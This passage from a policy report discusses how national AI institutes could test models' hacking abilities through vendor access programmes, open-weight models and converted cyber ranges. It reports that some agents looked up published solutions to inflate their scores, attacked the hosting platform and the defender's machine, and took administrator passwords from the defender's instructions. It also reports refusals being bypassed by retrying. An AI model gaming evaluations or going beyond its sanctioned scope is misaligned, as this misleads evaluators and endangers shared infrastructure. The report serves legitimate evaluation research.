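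Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of command-line work, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent. The gap should be much wider on hacking tasks, because Fable's safeguards let users look for vulnerabilities but block some of the work of turning them into attacks. A Korean evaluator testing Fable in September could therefore have measured how well the model finds vulnerabilities, but would have got a misleadingly low score for how well it exploits them.

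When the filters on the public version of Opus 5.5 catch a cyber task, the service either refuses it or passes it to the older Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary by Park Jung-hwan on a Korean developers' forum. A tester who missed the switch could publish a score for Opus 5.5 that partly reflected Opus 4.8's performance. Reading the logs, as J-AISI does, would be the best protection.

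On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider Cyber Verification Program, and that opened Mythos 5.1 to applicants outside the original American group. The programme has three levels:

| Level | Who can apply | Work allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, individual researchers | Defensive work |
| Red Team Access | Penetration-testing firms and company red teams | Also offensive testing |
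| Specialized Access | Allied governments, systemically important firms, some security companies | Also high-risk offensive testing |

Every level includes Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic blocks less at each step up. The top level is open to allied governments, so the cyber agencies of all five countries could presumably apply, and perhaps their AI institutes too. This is the first published way that one of them might run offensive tests on Anthropic's strongest available model with few safeguards. No public announcement shows that any of the five has been admitted.

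The programme still has a drawback for testers, because participants must let Anthropic retain their data. A company that scans its own code may not mind, but an institute that has spent months on a private cyber range would be giving Anthropic a record of how the model attacked the range. Even if Anthropic never copied the range, the transcripts could end up in future training data by accident. The institute would have to negotiate an exception or accept that its range will be useful for less time.

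Other developers have made similar arrangements. Google offered Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program before general release. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that such arrangements were already letting AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. Evaluators who want to compare models from different developers must therefore apply to each company separately, under separate terms.

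### Open-weight models as the way round

An institute that downloads a model avoids nearly all of these conditions. It can publish what it likes and keep its private tests on its own machines, and no government can switch the model off. Safeguards are only a minor obstacle. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given. UK AISI got past occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro by trying again.

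The institute gives up access to frontier models, and estimates of how far open-weight models trail them depend on the test. In July, UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, based on two comparisons. On individual hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On cyber ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. UK AISI is less confident in the cyber range comparison because it has fewer ranges than puzzles. On 16 October, *Open-weight models*, a page of analyses by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking.

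Models can catch up faster on a single skill than they do on average. In June Anthropic expected many rivals to reach Mythos's level within six to twelve months, but GLM-5.3 came close to it on ExploitBench in less than three months. A government that plans around an average lag of half a year could therefore be unprepared on the skill that matters most to it.

Open-weight models are also dangerous enough to be worth testing in their own right. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in the source code but not yet shipped them to users, so an attacker could have used the exploits in the meantime. A national institute could run a similar experiment on software that its own ministries use, which foreign testers have no particular reason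 to examine.

The lag behind closed models grows between releases, however. If Epoch's figure runs from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, the model roughly matched the closed models of January or February. An institute that tested it in December would be studying abilities that closed models had first shown ten or eleven months earlier. By then GPT-6.2 Astra was solving UK AISI's hardened range every time.

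The institutes could also test models built in their own countries. Korea is funding a foundation model specialised in cybersecurity and giving a single consortium the use of 256 Nvidia B200 processors for ten months. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud each led a bid. Because the state is supplying the computing, the Korean institute could ask for the model before release and with its refusals removed. It could then practise a full pre-release test, though the model will probably be weaker than the best American ones.

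Neither route lets a country work out for itself how far open models lag behind closed ones, because that also requires scores for the closed models. Each of the five can test GLM-5.3 as well as anyone, but must rely on UK AISI or Epoch AI for the size of the gap until it gets into the upper levels of a programme like Anthropic's with permission to publish.

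## Whether national cyber ranges could be used to test AI models

All five countries can download GLM-5.3, but to test whether it could carry out a whole intrusion, they would need a network for it to attack. UK AISI took five months to build one such network, Zero Energy. The five countries already have cyber ranges, which are imitation networks where officials, soldiers and company staff practise, and converting one might take less time than building from scratch. The main obstacle is that these ranges mostly train defenders, while an offensive test needs a network that a model can actually break into, repeatedly and under the same conditions.

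### What the five countries already run

Japan's best-documented exercise is CYDER, run by the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public research institute. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, it teaches IT staff from government bodies, infrastructure operators and others how to handle an attack on their own organisation. NICT holds about 100 group sessions a year for roughly 3,000 people. Online preparatory lessons brought the total for fiscal 2025 to more than 8,200 participants, according to slides by Daisuke Inoue, who heads NICT's cybersecurity research institute.

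Two other NICT systems may suit AI testing better. STARDUST runs several imitation company networks at once to lure in real attackers and let analysts watch them. Testing an AI attacker requires a similar setup. CYROP opens NICT's exercise platform to outside trainers, so NICT already has experience sharing it. Inoue does not mention anyone using an AI agent as an attacker on these systems.

J-AISI could seek access to NICT's cyber ranges, since it says it has partnership agreements with five bodies, including NICT. Universities might also provide ranges. CybExer (2026), an Estonian company that makes cyber ranges, gave technical support to Keio University in April and plans to extend its work in Japan to power and manufacturing.

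Singapore has two research facilities that could help test AI models. iTrust, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, has small working models of water and power plants on which researchers practise attack and defence. The National Cybersecurity R&D Laboratory, at the National University of Singapore, provides machines on which researchers can build test networks. In Korea, KISA has a training range for security staff, and in Canada, the Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst at Toronto Metropolitan University offers one to organisations. It is unclear whether anyone has run an AI attacker on these ranges, or what ranges the Korean and Canadian armed forces have.

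In France, the armed forces have most of the relevant skills. General Emmanuel Naëgelen commands COMCYBER, the military cyber command, which regularly runs an exercise called DEFNET. In June he told parliament that COMCYBER carries out offensive operations while ANSSI is purely defensive (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu, Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2026). Technicians from the two bodies are in daily contact, and COMCYBER can reinforce ANSSI in a major crisis. Through ANSSI, INESIA could therefore plausibly reach people who know how to attack a network. Naëgelen did not discuss cyber ranges or the testing of AI models.

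### Locked Shields

The largest shared exercise is Locked Shields, which the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia has organised every year since 2010. This year more than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part, in 16 teams. Each team had two days to protect a fictional country's power grid, mobile networks and other systems from about 8,000 attacks, according to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), which also lists iTrust and the Singaporean laboratory as partners. A team looks after more than 140 physical and virtual machines (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation*, 2025). Teams earn points for stopping attacks, reporting them and keeping services running.

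Singapore and France have done well in Locked Shields. Singapore's joint team with Latvia came first this year and France's with Sweden came third, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) reports that Singapore's team with Germany and France's with Poland finished in the top three the year before. Japan entered with Lithuania. NEC helped design and build the Japanese team's exercise environment and trained its members beforehand (NEC, 2026). It also worked on J-AISI's tool for checking harmful output, so it has experience of both cyber exercises and AI testing.

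These results are good evidence that Singapore and France have people who know what a well-defended network looks like, but much weaker evidence about how well they could test AI models, because the teams defend a network that the organisers built.

AI agents have already taken part as defenders. Pihelgas (2026), who works for the software company Dynatrace, describes how a research team from CCDCOE, the Netherlands Defence Academy and armasuisse (the Swiss defence procurement office) tried out defensive agents at the exercise and its rehearsals. None of those three bodies belongs to the five countries. In one experiment, several machines had the same weakness, but the agents did not share what they knew, so each found it separately and at a different time.

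In March, two Anthropic research fellows entered a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents as defenders in a student contest in the United States. The agents protected the same network and got the same assignments as the student teams, and the organisers scored them in the same way. qweary (2026), who took part as an attacker, also used a group of AI agents. An exercise built for people can evidently accommodate agents, but a contest provides only one run, and a test needs many runs.

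### What has to change

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a trial of converting training ranges into tests for AI models. The team connected an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 to commercial training ranges, including two exercises from a company that supplies armies and governments. In a little over four hours, the agent took over 11 of the 13 machines it found in an imitation company network. In a military scenario, it took over everything after about 48 hours across several sessions. Some of the team work for the range company and others for a firm that develops AI security agents, so they have a commercial interest in showing that present ranges need AI defenders. For an institute, their account of what went wrong is more useful than these results.

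An exercise for defenders can use a staged attack because trainees only need to see its traces, but a model that plays the attacker needs real flaws it can exploit. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate intrusions, separates three layers: a plan of the attack and the skills it should test, the machines with their real flaws, and a checklist for scoring. An institute could use the same structure for an offensive test, which would let it replace an outdated machine without changing what the test measures.

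Every run has to begin from the same state, but agents change passwords and break things, so software should restore the whole network between runs and check that every service responds. In the first session on the company network, some workstations crashed, and the agent finished with 6 machines instead of 11.

Testing an AI model takes many identical copies of a network at short notice, whereas a training class needs one network per team for a day. Commercial cloud services can supply the copies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), says it issued more than 50 accounts to the Locked Shields teams. A defence ministry might refuse to put its range on an American company's servers, and would then need enough hardware of its own to run the copies.

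Giving an AI agent a channel into a cyber range is simple in principle. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added two machines to each range, one for an attacker and one for a defender, and changed only their password and remote-login settings. Keeping the connection alive was harder. On another commercial range, 8 of 10 runs with an older model ended early because of dropped connections or frozen tools. Losing the connection may end an agent's run, whereas a person would log back in.

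An open-weight model can run inside a range's sealed network, but a closed model runs on its developer's servers. The scaffold for a closed model therefore has to sit outside the network, send the model's commands in through a single monitored link and carry the results back out. The developer then sees everything sent to the model, which may rule out a military range.

**Sealed internet access.** On one range the agent appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers could verify only 14 after finding that it had looked up published solutions. Agents that got stuck also began attacking the platform hosting the range and the defender's machine. In one run the attacker read the defender's instructions on a computer they shared and found administrator passwords there. The researchers responded with stricter instructions and separate machines. On a platform that also trains thousands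 of officials, instructions alone would be a poor safeguard, and I expect NICT or any other owner would insist on separate hardware.

**Full logging.** Some commercial ranges do not let customers see the target machines' logs, so a tester cannot work out why an attack failed. The tester needs those logs as well as the model's own text and commands, which together make a lot of data. Dijk and colleagues collected more than 400 gigabytes of network traffic and 6 million log entries from one rehearsal for Locked Shields in 2024. An institute must also protect its logs, because they could help to train AI attackers. Experts have given the same warning about records from Chinese ranges, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a briefing from the American policy institute IAPS.

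Scoring an attack by the number of machines captured can be misleading. When the researchers added an AI defender to the company network, the attacker captured 6 machines instead of 11 but still gained control of the central system that manages all user accounts. A score based on steps towards that goal would have shown that the defender slowed the attack without stopping it.

Without a human baseline, nobody can tell whether a score of four steps out of six is impressive. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compares AI defenders with five people experienced in reading logs, who did the same task with simple tools. Training organisations have plenty of people available, but CYDER's trainees are mostly learning to defend, in teams and with tutors. The baseline for an offensive test needs experienced penetration testers, each working alone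 from the same starting point as the model.

### A one-day exercise turned into a test

CYDER's beginner and intermediate courses each last one day. Teams of up to four work on a virtual copy of an organisation's network, following a scenario based on a real incident (NICT, 2026). They detect the attack, set priorities, respond, report it and plan what to do afterwards.

In an invented example with the same structure, a town hall has eight machines. On the training day, a script makes it look as if a clerk opened a malicious attachment and somebody copied the list of residents. The trainees spend the day working out what happened and writing a report for the mayor.

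To turn this into a test, the institute first sets the task, which is for a model working alone to start from the clerk's computer and copy a dummy record from the residents' database. The builders then replace the staged attack with real weaknesses, such as a password in an old memo and a backup account with too many rights. A penetration tester carries out the attack by hand to prove that the route works. The builders divide the route into six steps and hide a random string at each one. The strings change on every run, and a program credits the model with a step when it returns the right string.

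| | Training day | Repeatable test |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | A script leaves traces | The model exploits working flaws |
| Participants | Four trainees and a tutor | One agent without help |
| Preparation | Staff set up the network | Software restores and checks all eight machines |
| Limit | One working day | Eight hours or 100 million tokens |
| Result | A discussion and a written report | Steps completed out of six |
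| Records | Trainees' notes | The model's text, its commands and the machines' logs |

If restoring the network takes half an hour, ten eight-hour runs on a single copy take 85 hours, which is most of a pre-release window like the four days UK AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra. On five copies of the network (forty machines), the runs take 17 hours. Testing four models would take just under three days on five copies, compared with two weeks on one.

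The institute then hires five penetration testers for a day each. If three of them finish, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate of such testers is about 15 to 95 per cent, so the baseline is only a rough guide. The times at which the testers complete each step may be more informative.

Staff then run a trial with GLM-5.3 to find broken machines. They repair the faults, freeze the network and give it a version number. If they later change the network, they have to run an old model again before they compare scores.

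In a second test, the trainees can watch the network while the model attacks, and staff can record when someone notices. UK AISI's published ranges have had no active defenders, and training organisations are well placed to supply them. Such a test is hard to repeat exactly because people differ from one another and learn from each attempt.

Tests with AI defenders are easier to repeat. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added an AI defender to the company network, which roughly tripled the time the attacker needed. In the military scenario, the attacker captured nothing when there was an AI defender. But the researchers stopped those runs after less than seven hours, while the undefended takeover had needed about 48. The network's strong passwords also explain much of the result with the weaker of the two defending models. The researchers tried each combination of scenario and defender once.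 Their results show that defenders are worth adding to a range, but not how much difference they make.

### Whether to borrow tests or build them

Converting one cyber range exercise gives an institute its own test for AI models. Whether this is worth the effort depends on which existing tests it could have borrowed instead.

In its guide for outside testers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that most testers start by surveying public benchmarks. It also tells them to consider the labour and computing a test requires. Public benchmarks also come with published scores for comparison, as J-AISI had for GLM-5.3.

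The shortage of experts is another reason to borrow a range. Naëgelen told parliament that France has a worrying shortage of cybersecurity professionals and that young engineers leave the forces for better-paid private jobs. He was talking about military recruitment, but building a good range takes the same people. Even a very good range may not last long, as Zero Energy showed.

IAPS says most assessments of AI hacking ability, including those of Mythos, rely mainly on what developers report, and it wants the US government to be able to check independently. Campus Cyber, the French industry hub, made a similar complaint in May, when it called for an independent European assessment.

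Their argument supports institutes running tests independently more than writing their own. J-AISI was able to check Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.3 with an American benchmark. An institute needs its own tasks only if it suspects that the benchmark is faulty or that the model has seen it. It is often reasonable to suspect that the model has seen it, and the Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce that risk. A public benchmark therefore works best as a first check, after which an institute can use a private range to test whether the model does as well on a network it cannot have read about.

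Local software is a stronger reason for an institute to build its own range. A model may do better or worse on the systems of a Japanese town hall or a Korean hospital, because such software is rare in its training data. Industrial equipment is a similar case. IAPS noted in its briefing on Mythos Preview that Project Glasswing seemed to leave out the big makers of industrial control systems. Singapore's model water plants would be a good place to test attacks on such equipment. Scores from an institute's own range would not be comparable with anyone else's, although the institute could run a few well-known models on both its own range and a borrowed one to connect the two scales.

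Suppliers can also withdraw access. Hack The Box, which sells hacking practice online, closed Battlegrounds, a service that researchers had used to test AI attackers and defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that nobody can now reproduce the tests that depended on it. A government partner could stop sharing a range for political reasons. A borrower can protect itself by obtaining a full copy of the range and the written right to keep using it, which costs far less than building one. The copy would still go out of date if the partner stopped supplying new versions.

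Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose using AI defenders to keep ranges difficult without constant rebuilding, because attackers and defenders would improve together. But if the defender changes every year, the score measures the attacker only relative to that year's defender, and a government could not tell how much attackers had improved. Testers could keep one fixed defender for comparisons over time and add a current one for realism.

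### Specialising

A compromise between the two positions is for each country to build one kind of test and borrow the rest. The Network split its July 2025 exercise between Singapore and Britain in a similar way.

The five countries might divide the work according to their existing facilities. Singapore could test attacks on industrial systems, and Japan could use CYDER's scenarios to test attacks on public offices. France could test whether defenders notice an AI attacker, if COMCYBER agreed to help. Korea could use KISA's experience of intrusions at Korean companies. Canada's Cyber Centre already exchanges intelligence with Britain and the United States, so Canada might find it easiest to borrow their ranges and concentrate on analysis. None of the five governments appears to have committed to such a plan.

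Specialising makes tests harder to keep secret if ten governments hold each one. Partners could instead send the model and scaffold to the country that owns the range and receive scores and selected logs in return. This works for open-weight models, but the developer of a closed model would have to agree to let another government's testers use it, and Anthropic and OpenAI have so far mostly set terms that cover one organisation at a time.

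The partners would also have to trust a score they could not reproduce. They could reduce this problem by sending an observer, or by asking the range's owner to test a model whose results on other ranges they already know. A good specialised range would give a small institute something to trade. At present, most of the five can offer little that Britain or the United States cannot already do for itself.
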